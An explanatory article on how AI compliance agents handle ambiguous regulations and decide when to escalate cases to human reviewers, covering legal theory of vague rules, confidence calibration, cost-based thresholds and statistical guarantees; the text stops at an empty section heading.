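# AI Compliance Agents and Ambiguous Regulations: When to Act and When to Escalate to a Person

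## How a compliance agent meets an unclear rule

An AI compliance agent is a computer system that applies legal or regulatory text to a case and can act on the result, such as by filing a notice or blocking a payment. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions about documents. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists systems for money-laundering checks, transfers of personal data and due diligence on drugs, along with commercial products that monitor changes in regulation. These agents are attractive partly because there is so much regulation to apply. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in the US Code of Federal Regulations alone.

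When a rule doesn't clearly settle a case, a compliance agent can either act on its best reading or escalate, which means passing the case to a person (the reviewer) to decide. In a common design, each answer has a confidence score, and the agent acts alone if the score is above a fixed threshold and escalates otherwise. A model may also abstain, which means declining to answer. Abstention becomes escalation only if someone then takes over the case.

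### One case from start to finish

Rhodes illustrates the problem with a rule that requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Suppose an investment firm learns on a Thursday that an adviser's brother has taken a sales job at a fund company, and that the adviser recommends the company's bond fund to clients. On Monday morning the case reaches the firm's compliance agent, which can send the clients a disclosure notice or close the case.

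The agent first searches statutes, regulations and firm policies for passages that fit the facts. A passage can fit well but come from the wrong country or from a version no longer in force, so some systems in the survey by Liu and colleagues check jurisdiction and date before they answer.

Next the agent splits the rule into predicates, the four separate conditions it imposes. The duty must cover this firm and this adviser, the brother's job must create a conflict of interest, the conflict must be material, and the agent must determine when the three business days end.

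The agent then applies each predicate to the facts. It needs little more than a calendar to work out the deadline. Counted from Friday, the period ends on Tuesday, so the agent has a day left. If the rule counts the day of discovery, the period ends on Monday and the agent must send the notice at once. The rule's definitions should settle which count applies. The agent can't calculate whether a conflict is "material" in the same way. As Rhodes points out, a program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would clear every disclosure that contained one, without anyone having assessed whether the conflict mattered.

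The agent now assigns a confidence to each answer. If it has a 95% chance of being right on each of the four predicates, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right on all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The final verdict can still be right despite some mistakes, since one failed condition is enough to lift the duty, but longer rules give the agent more chances to make them.

Finally, the agent acts or escalates. The deadline still applies after escalation, so a reviewer who gets this case on Monday has until Tuesday, or possibly only until that evening.

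Under a US rule on cyberattacks, public companies must report a material incident within four business days of determining that it is material, and they must make that determination without unreasonable delay, according to the National Law Review. Even a deadline may therefore require judgement, because someone must decide that the incident is material before the four days can be counted. Deciding how much delay is "unreasonable" also takes judgement.

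### Where the doubt comes from

The agent's answer can be doubtful for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what help a person can give.

| Source of doubt | In the conflict case | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Is a brother's sales job enough to make the conflict "material"? | A decision, unless earlier rulings cover the facts |
| Word with two meanings | Does "disclose" mean telling the clients or telling the regulator? | Often a look-up in the definitions; otherwise a decision |
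| Gap | The rule mentions spouses and children and is silent on siblings | A decision |
| Conflicting rules | A privacy rule forbids naming the brother's employer | A look-up if one rule has priority; otherwise a decision |
| Missing or contradictory facts | Two records give different dates for the start of the job | A look-up, if the evidence exists |
| The model's ignorance of settled law | The regulator has already ruled on relatives in sales jobs, and the agent has not found the ruling | A look-up |

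*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, and the reader must choose between them. "Harmful", for example, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term such as "tall" has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so the difficulty is in deciding whether it applies. Many terms are both. Even if a reader takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm, it remains unclear how much distress counts.

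Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) also look for words with unclear references and for omissions in *DRIP-R*, a set of test cases based on Amazon's returns policy. Its forty cases contain an average of 2.95 ambiguities each. The researchers chose the cases for their ambiguity, so the average doesn't show how often doubt arises in practice, but it does suggest that a single dispute, such as one over whether a returned item is "unused", can easily involve several sources of doubt.

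People can interpret a rule differently and still agree on what to do. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) therefore measures ambiguity by how much readers disagree about the consequences. If two lawyers define "conflict of interest" differently but both want the notice sent, the agent can send it.

An agent can resolve some conflicts between rules by looking up the legal system's rules of priority. A statute overrides a regulation made under it, and a specific provision usually overrides a general one. When two of these priority rules conflict, someone has to choose between them. Cases that a rule doesn't mention are harder. If a rule lists only spouses and children, its drafters may have forgotten siblings or left them out on purpose, and deciding which means interpreting the rule.

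The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the term "gap of knowledge" for cases that nobody can classify because too little is known about the facts, and "gap of recognition" for cases that nobody can classify because the concept is too vague. Lawyers fill gaps of knowledge with presumptions and close gaps of recognition by redefining the concept. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) objects that Alchourrón and Bulygin also treated vagueness as a kind of ignorance, which leaves no good reason to insist on the distinction. The objection may well be right as philosophy, but the distinction still matters to a compliance desk, which may be able to look up the date the brother started work but not the exact boundary of "material".

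A middling score on whether something is "material" can result from a vague rule or from a model that lacks information about settled law, and the two are hard to tell apart. If the regulator ruled on the point last year, a person with access to the ruling can resolve the question in two minutes without using any judgement. A reviewer who receives only the score has to check for both possibilities.

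### Open texture, rules and standards

In a lecture published in 1958, which Harvard's *legal theory* page quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a classic account of how a rule's words can fail to settle a case. He imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases.

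Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains, in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", why further searching cannot clear up some doubts about a rule. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. When someone brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles, nobody has yet weighed the children's pleasure against other people's quiet. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture". Canons of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they are themselves general rules in general words. Whoever resolves such a case makes something like a "choice between open alternatives".

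Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, thought even the core was less certain than this. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's argument that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the rule should exclude it. If Fuller was right, an agent that matches a rule's words without considering its purpose can be confidently wrong even in cases that look plain.

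Courts do split over such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The law forbade the use of a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, but the appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the coop was a vehicle under an Act intended partly to protect road surfaces. A dictionary could not have settled the disagreement, but after the appeal anyone could look up how the law treated coops on wheels. Within a firm, a reviewer's decision on one escalated case can likewise settle later cases, provided the agent can find it and the regulator does not disagree.

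Philosophers still dispute what a judge does in a case like Burr's. Hart held that the law leaves the judge discretion, while Ronald Dworkin held that there is almost always a right answer. The dispute affects what a confidence number can mean. On Dworkin's view, "70% likely to be material" is an estimate about a question that already has an answer. On Hart's view, there may be no answer yet, and the number is at most a forecast of what a reviewer, a regulator or a court will decide. A firm can use a forecast on either view, but a firm that uses one should know whose decision it forecasts.

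Open texture affects all general words. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow instead distinguished laws by when they get their content. In *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. In the conflict case, "within three business days" is a rule, of the kind lawyers call bright-line, while "material" is a standard. Kaplow argued that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, which has to be done in every case. A firm with thousands of cases a day therefore has a strong motive to let its agent treat a standard as a rule.

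American securities regulators have warned against one version of that shortcut. Auditors habitually treated a misstatement in a company's accounts as immaterial if it fell under 5%. In a bulletin in the Federal Register (1999), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that exclusive reliance on this or any other numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An agent that learned the 5% cut-off from old files and relied on it alone would consistently repeat the auditors' mistake.

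Standards that use words like "material" still have easy cases. Hart noted that under a duty to charge a "fair rate", some rates are so high that nobody could defend them. If the adviser in the example owned half of the fund company, no reviewer would need long to call that stake material. Whether a model can tell a deadline from a judgement is a separate question from whether it gets a given case right.

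### Where the confidence number comes from

Engineers have four usual ways of attaching a confidence score to an answer. One uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) before it produces the next one. If the question allows only "yes" or "no", the probabilities of those two tokens can serve as the confidence. For example, if "yes" gets 0.72, "no" gets 0.18 and all other tokens together get 0.10, the confidence in "yes" relative to "no" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This method takes almost no extra computation, but the score is only the probability of the next word. If the model has already written a page of reasoning in favour of materiality, "yes" may be nearly certain to follow, however poor the reasoning. Some providers also withhold these probabilities from their customers.

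Alternatively, the firm can tell the model to state a confidence percentage, such as 85%, along with its answer. This can be done with any model. But the model generates that figure as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often such answers are right.

Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts the answers, so eight answers of "material" out of ten give a score of 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed and detects only inconsistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Rhodes met this problem when sampling five readings of each fact behind 20 predicates. The median predicate came back identical every time, whether or not it called for judgement.

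Finally, a firm can train a separate model on past cases with known outcomes. Given a case and the agent's answer, this model estimates the probability that the answer is right. Its advantage is that it is trained to estimate exactly what the firm wants to know. But training requires a set of decided cases, and some of them become outdated when the regulator changes its view of materiality.

### How to measure a confidence score

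A firm can test whether a score is trustworthy by running the agent on cases that reviewers have already decided. Suppose the agent gets seven of ten materiality cases right. "Right" here means that the agent agreed with the reviewers, which may be all it can mean for a standard. Two scoring methods, A and B, rate the same ten answers.

| Cases | Agent's answers | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
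| 1–6 | Right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8–10 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Calibration means that confidence matches results, so 90% of the answers given 90% confidence should be right. Score B was perfectly calibrated on these cases, since it gave every answer 0.70 and 70% of them were right. Score A was not perfectly calibrated, since all six answers it gave 0.95 were right but only one of the four it gave 0.80 was.

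Expected calibration error turns this into a single figure. One sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For A this gives 0.6 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.80| = 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.25, and for B it gives zero. The result depends on the grouping. If all ten of A's answers are in one group, their average confidence is 0.89 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the error falls to 0.19 although the scores are the same.

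AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. Here it is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Under A, the right answer scores higher in 18 pairs and ties in three, so the AUROC is (18 + 1.5) / 21, or about 0.93. Under B, all 21 pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

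Coverage is the share of cases that the agent decides itself. With a threshold of 0.90, score A gives a coverage of 60%. The agent acts on six cases, all correctly, and the reviewer gets the other four, three of which the agent had wrong. Score B is 0.70 for every case, so a threshold below 0.70 lets through all ten answers, including the three wrong ones, and a threshold above 0.70 sends everything to the reviewer. Score A therefore works well for choosing which cases to escalate and score B is useless for it, even though score B is perfectly calibrated and score A is badly calibrated.

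A firm can easily produce a score like B by accident. If it knows its agent gets 70% of materiality cases right, it can assign 0.70 to each one and report perfect calibration.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Changing A's 0.95 scores to 1.00 and its 0.80 scores to 0.25 reduces its calibration error on these ten cases to zero, while the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. A real firm would fit the new scores on one set of cases and test them on another, and would want far more than ten cases. Relabelling can't make B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because B gives both the same score. Calibration still matters when the scores rank answers well, since a firm that sets its threshold by weighing the cost of a wrong action against the cost of a review needs to know how often answers at each score are wrong.

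## What the theory says about setting a threshold

A firm sets a threshold by comparing the loss it can expect if the agent acts on its own answer with what it pays to have a person look at the case first. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this formulation to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

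### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong action, h the cost of a review and r the rate at which reviewers err. Assume that a right action costs nothing and that a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the agent's. If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it escalates, the firm pays h for certain and loses C with probability r. Acting is cheaper when

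(1 − p)C < h + rC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the threshold:

p > 1 − r − h/C

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose a wrong action costs $3,000 and a review costs $60, so h/C is 0.02. The threshold is 0.98 if reviewers are perfect and 0.93 if they err 5% of the time. For example, acting on an answer that has a 95% chance of being right costs $150 on average. A perfect review costs $60, so the agent should escalate. If reviewers err 5% of the time, a review costs $210 on average ($60 plus $150 for errors), so the agent should act. A firm that wrongly assumes its reviewers are perfect will pay them to handle cases that its agent would handle more cheaply.

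The threshold also depends heavily on C, the cost of an error. If reviewers are perfect and a review still costs $60, the threshold is 0.90 when an error costs $600 and 0.998 when it costs $30,000. If an error costs less than $60, review isn't worth paying for, however unsure the agent is. Lonkar concludes that no single threshold can suit tasks whose errors have different consequences.

The easiest quantity in the formula to find is h. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated it by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly pay. C may include a fine, the work of correcting the error and the loss of a client. Firms rarely have good figures for it, although researchers have estimated the cost of some tax errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids putting a price on errors by limiting the share of cases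 that the system may reject. A limit is easier to administer, but someone still has to decide what share is acceptable.

The value of r should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive, which are probably harder than average. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that reviewing a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on that set. In their test, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse.

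Finally, p has to be the actual probability that the agent's answer is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If an agent overstates its confidence by four points, a threshold of 0.98 lets it act on answers with a 94% chance of being right. Acting on such an answer costs $180 on average, three times the price of a review.

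For a standard such as "material", p should be the chance that a regulator or a court would agree with the answer, since the firm incurs C when they disagree. A score calibrated against the firm's own reviewers will be too high if those reviewers share a mistaken habit.

To apply the rule, however, the agent only has to know which side of the threshold an answer's true probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.80, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A firm checking calibration should therefore look hardest at scores near its threshold.

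*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the cost of the agent's remaining work, which raises the threshold by that cost divided by C. If reviewers are perfect and $30 of searching remains, the threshold in the $3,000 example rises from 0.98 to 0.99. An agent should therefore escalate more readily at the start of a long job than near the end, when escalating would save less.

### Two errors with different costs

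The basic rule gives every wrong action the same cost, but compliance agents usually face two kinds of error, and one can be far more expensive than the other. Suppose an agent screens payments. Clearing a payment that breaks the rules costs $30,000, blocking a lawful one costs $600, and a review costs $60. Let v be the probability of a violation, and assume reviewers make no mistakes.

Clearing the payment costs $30,000v on average, which is less than $60 when v is below 0.2%. Blocking it costs $600(1 − v), which is less than $60 when v is above 90%. The range between those two thresholds is the review band, where the payment should go to a person. The agent must be 99.8% sure before it clears a payment but only 90% sure before it blocks one, so a single confidence threshold cannot work for both.

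Without reviewers, the agent could only clear or block a payment, and blocking would be cheaper whenever v exceeded 600/30,600, or about 2%. It would block a payment with a 5% chance of violation, even though 19 out of 20 such payments are lawful. In this example, most of the benefit of cheap review goes to customers whose payments are lawful but unusual.

Reviewer error can shrink the band drastically. Yu and colleagues charge each reviewer mistake at the price of the error it leads to. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong whatever the truth is, a review costs

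60 + 0.05 × [30,000v + 600(1 − v)] = 90 + 1,470v

The agent should now clear a payment when the chance of a violation is below about 0.3% and block it when the chance is above about 25%. At a 50% chance, blocking costs $300 on average and a review costs $825, mostly because the reviewer may let a real violation through. The calculation depends on the assumption that reviewers miss 5% of violations even when a case looks bad, which may be too pessimistic. It also counts only the firm's costs, not those of a customer whose lawful payment is blocked. A law may also require a person to look at the case, regardless of which option costs the firm least.

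Thresholds this close to zero are hard to apply. Yu and colleagues tested the two-sided rule on a model that uses weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. Missing a warm day counted as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. The system therefore had to escalate a "safe" verdict if its chance of being wrong exceeded 1%, but a "warm" verdict only if that chance exceeded 33%.

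In one comparison, a separately trained error estimator that used six kinds of signal ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to a higher loss than Chow's rule applied to that confidence, 0.567 review units a day against 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The estimator had to recognise risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days of data. A compliance agent that must tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk has an even harder task.

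### From one predicate to a whole action

In these formulas, p is the chance that the whole action is right. A firm that applies its threshold to each predicate separately can let the agent act when it should escalate. The chances of being right on independent predicates multiply, as they did for the four predicates of the conflict rule. With 20 predicates at 98% each, the chance of being right on all of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Every predicate meets the 0.98 threshold, but if any mistake makes the whole action wrong, the expected loss from acting is about $1,000, compared with $60 for a review. The agent would need about 99.9% on each predicate for the whole action to reach 98%.

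Errors are rarely independent. The chance that the whole action is right stays at 98% if all the errors come from one misread definition and so occur together, but falls to 60% if no two ever occur together. A firm cannot work out from the individual scores where in that range its agent lies. Lonkar advises calibrating confidence at the level where the decision happens, which for a compliance agent means checking how often complete actions turn out right.

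Predicate scores are still useful for deciding what to ask the reviewer. Suppose the agent has a 99.95% chance of being right on each of 19 bright-line predicates and a 90% chance on whether a conflict is "material". The whole action then has an 89% chance of being right, too low for either threshold in the $3,000 example. If a reliable reviewer settles only whether the conflict is material, the chance rises to 99% without anyone rechecking the other 19 predicates.

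### Getting the model to apply the threshold itself

So far, a program outside the model has applied the threshold by comparing a score with a number. A developer can also try to make the model itself decline when its confidence is too low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests encourage guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that declines to answer.

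They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and scoring accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 at 0.9.

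This is Chow's rule in different units. In the $3,000 example with perfect reviewers, a right action saves the $60 review and a wrong one costs $2,940 more than a review. The loss is 49 times the saving, which matches the odds of being right at 98% confidence (0.98/0.02).

Training a model on this score was difficult. When one group of researchers tried it, the model behaved much the same way whatever target it received. Another group, He, He and colleagues (2026), later traced the failure to the training algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The algorithm samples several answers to each question and divides their rewards by how much the rewards vary. When a group of answers contains only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a target of 0.9 teaches the model the same thing as a target of 0.5. He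 and colleagues removed the division and damped the largest penalties as training went on. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a small model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the higher target.

A firm that cannot retrain a model can describe the payoffs in the prompt. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asked for a confidence figure and included some principles about honesty. With those payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. On questions about obscure facts, the share GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and its error rate on those it answered fell from 53% to 36%. That is a large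 improvement, but a model that applied the payoffs correctly would have been wrong on no more than 30% of the questions it answered.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied two skills separately, estimating p and using it to weigh the risk of an error against the burden of an escalation. They gave eight models the likely accuracy of a prediction, in tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was about 54% for two of the models and 91% or more for four others, and model size did not explain the difference. When told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time, compared with 62% without that information. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. After training on worked calculations of the trade-off, the model made the right choice essentially every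 time, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model used an invented figure and its score fell to about 84%. The trade-off is easy to teach, so estimating p is the main obstacle.

One practical reason to keep the threshold outside the model is that it is easier to adjust there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that most models trained to abstain have a fixed coverage, whereas anyone can move an external threshold. If a regulator doubles a fine, the firm only has to change one number. The researchers also found that, at the same coverage, models trained only for accuracy and then filtered by a separate confidence estimator had average error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than models trained with three abstention methods.

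### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Another approach works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, and limits the error rate among the answers that the system accepts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm of this kind for image classifiers and similar systems, and Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models. The firm proceeds as follows:

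1. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in building the agent, run the agent on them, and record each score and whether the answer was right.
2. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while its bound stays within the limit.

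The bound is necessary because a small sample can have a low error rate by luck. Suppose the limit is a 2% error rate, the firm wants 95% confidence, and it tests one threshold. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.98ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 149, so 149 accepted cases without an error are enough to certify the threshold. With one error, the firm needs 236 cases. For a limit of 0.1%, Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 cases without an error are needed.

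An agent whose true error rate is 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing such a test by getting through 149 cases without a mistake. A firm with a good agent should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors.

The next table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented cases and three candidate thresholds. Any of the three could pass by chance, so the firm splits the permitted 5% risk of a false certificate equally among them, and each bound has to hold with 98.3% confidence.

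| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The firm should choose 0.95. The lower threshold of 0.90 also kept the observed error rate under 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. The number of cases needed grows slowly as the firm tests more thresholds. With 20 candidates, a threshold would need 297 cases without an error, compared with 149 if it were the only candidate.

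Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns. If a threshold accepts ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter one drops five of the right answers, the error rate among the accepted answers doubles from 10% to 20%. Conformal prediction, the paper's subject, is one of a family of methods that use held-out labelled cases to give guarantees without assuming anything about how the model works.

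No method can certify an error-prone agent to decide a large share of cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of cases on which a system must abstain. If an agent would be wrong on 20% of all cases, and the limit is 2% of the cases it decides, it must abstain on at least (0.20 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 18%, even if its scores separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Realistic scores separate them imperfectly, so the agent must abstain on more.

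A certificate limits the average error rate among accepted cases, while the cost rule applies to each case individually. Suppose an agent accepts 90 cases with a 99.9% chance of being right and ten with an 82% chance. The average error rate is 1.9%, within the limit, but accepting each of the ten has an expected cost of $540 in the $3,000 example, so they should have gone to a reviewer for $60 each. A firm can use both, setting the threshold by cost and then checking the resulting error rate.

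The labelled cases have to include some that the agent would have handled alone. Reviewers normally see only what the agent escalates, so a compliance firm has to pay people to check a random sample of the cases the agent cleared or blocked, including many that look obvious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a related difficulty in fraud detection, where a company may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through.

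### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the future cases come from the same source, so that nobody could tell from the data which came first. An amendment to the rule breaks this assumption. If the regulator extends the conflict rule to siblings, the old labels record the right answers under the old rule. The certificate does not apply to the amended rule until the firm has labelled new cases.

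A change in the mix of cases can also push the error rate over the limit, even if the law and the agent stay the same. Suppose 90% of accepted cases depend on deadlines, where the agent errs 0.5% of the time, and 10% depend on materiality, where it errs 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 1.45%, under the 2% limit. If the firm takes over a competitor and materiality cases rise to 30% of accepted cases, the overall rate rises to 3.35%.

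Such failures are common in experiments. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models that make decisions under changed conditions. A threshold certified on pooled data broke a 5% limit in 6 of 27 tests.

One safeguard is to detect unfamiliar cases and send them all to people. Yu and colleagues built such a detector and applied their river model to ten other measuring stations. The detector flagged every case, so every case went to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. The detector would also miss an amended rule, because it detects unusual inputs, and an amendment changes the right answers without changing the kinds of payments and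 conflicts that arrive. A firm therefore needs a list of which thresholds depend on which provisions, so that it can suspend the affected thresholds when a provision is amended.

A valid guarantee covers only the average error rate, so an agent can meet it while getting every case under one rule wrong. *SAGE-CP* (2026) proves how concentrated the errors can be. For a compliance agent with a 2% limit, this means that if one rule accounts for 2% of accepted cases, the agent could be wrong on all of them and still meet the limit. If a rule accounts for 10% of accepted cases, the agent could be wrong on up to 20% of them.

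These are worst cases, but milder versions occur in practice. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited forecasts for patients with Alzheimer's disease. The guarantee always held on average but fell short for the highest-risk group in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and error limit. In compliance, the risk of a shortfall is greatest for rare and difficult rules, which contribute few cases to the average.

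A firm could fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rule, but that takes a lot of data. With 50 rules and 149 clean cases for each, it would need 7,450 accepted cases that people have checked. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) adds that a separate guarantee for each rule is not a guarantee for all of them together. If each of 50 guarantees has a 5% chance of being wrong, some of them probably are. Splitting the 5% among all 50 raises the requirement to 342 clean cases per rule, or 17,100 in total. Most firms will never see that many cases under their rarer rules. They can leave those rules to people, or group similar rules together and accept a guarantee that holds only on average within each group.

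### When there are too few reviewers

The basic rule assumes that a reviewer is always available for $60. If the agent escalates 300 cases a day and the staff can handle 100, someone has to choose. Yu and colleagues prove that the firm should review the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the expected loss from acting minus the cost of review. These need not be the cases with the lowest confidence:

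| Case | Chance the agent is right | Cost of an error | Expected loss from acting | Saving from a perfect $60 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late internal form | 60% | $400 | $160 | $100 |
| Conflict disclosure | 90% | $3,000 | $300 | $240 |
| Large foreign payment | 98% | $30,000 | $600 | $540 |

A queue sorted by confidence would put the internal form first and the foreign payment last. If the firm has time for only two reviews, it should skip reviewing the form.

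A shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher price for review. If the last case that fits into the day saves $240, then reviewing any other case means giving up that $240 as well as paying $60, so the effective price is $300. For errors that cost $3,000, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.90. Each additional reviewer is worth less than the one before, because reviewers take the most valuable cases first.

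Lowering the threshold to match the number of cases reviewers can handle may breach the firm's error limit. Lonkar treats reviewer capacity and the error limit as constraints that a threshold must satisfy together. If no threshold satisfies both, the system isn't fit to act alone, and the firm shouldn't relax the error limit after seeing the test results. It can hire more reviewers, restrict the agent to easier rules or improve the agent.

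Reviewers may also become less accurate as their workload rises. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the reviewer's reliability falls as the number of escalations rises, and that number depends on the threshold. Suppose reviewers err 1% of the time under a light load and 5% under a heavy one. In the $3,000 example, the best threshold is then 0.97 for the light load and 0.93 for the heavy one. A firm that starts at 0.97 may escalate so many cases that its reviewers tire and make more errors, so 0.97 is no longer the best threshold. The firm has to look for a threshold that produces the same reviewer error rate that was used to calculate it.

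### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold uses one average error rate for all reviewers and all cases. Learning to defer replaces the threshold with a trained model that predicts, for each case, whether the agent or a person would do better. Suppose an error costs $3,000 and a review costs $60. On an obscure exemption, the agent has an 85% chance of being right, and the reviewer, who has never seen the exemption before, has a 70% chance. Acting costs $450 on average and escalating costs $960. On a second case, the agent has a 95% chance of being right, and the reviewer, who knows the client well, has a 99.9% chance. Acting costs $150 on average and escalating costs $63. The agent should keep the first case and escalate the second, even though it is more confident about the second, so no threshold on its confidence would handle both cases correctly.

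If there are several reviewers, the system must also choose who gets each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that simple versions of such a system would send every case to the best analyst, who should instead get the cases that the others are most likely to get wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore assigns cases jointly, with a limit on each person's workload, and tests the method on fraud detection.

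There is little evidence that learning to defer works with real staff. To train such a system, a firm needs records of what its reviewers decided on many kinds of cases and whether those decisions were right, and the records become less useful as reviewers leave or gain experience. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset built for this research, uses simulated experts because large sets of human decisions are scarce and expensive. Yu and colleagues also trained two simplified forms of learning to defer on their river data, using simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time. The two methods cost 1.05 and 1.31 review units a day, more than twice as much as Chow's rule from 1970.

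## Experiments on legal questions with a known answer

A firm can set a sensible threshold only if its agent's confidence reliably indicates how often the agent is right. Researchers can check this with legal questions that have an agreed answer. They can also remove information the answer depends on, or add a fact that contradicts it, and see whether the model still answers. A compliance agent can easily face both problems in practice. The ruling it needs may be missing from its search results, or two records may give different dates for the same event.

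### When the right authority is missing

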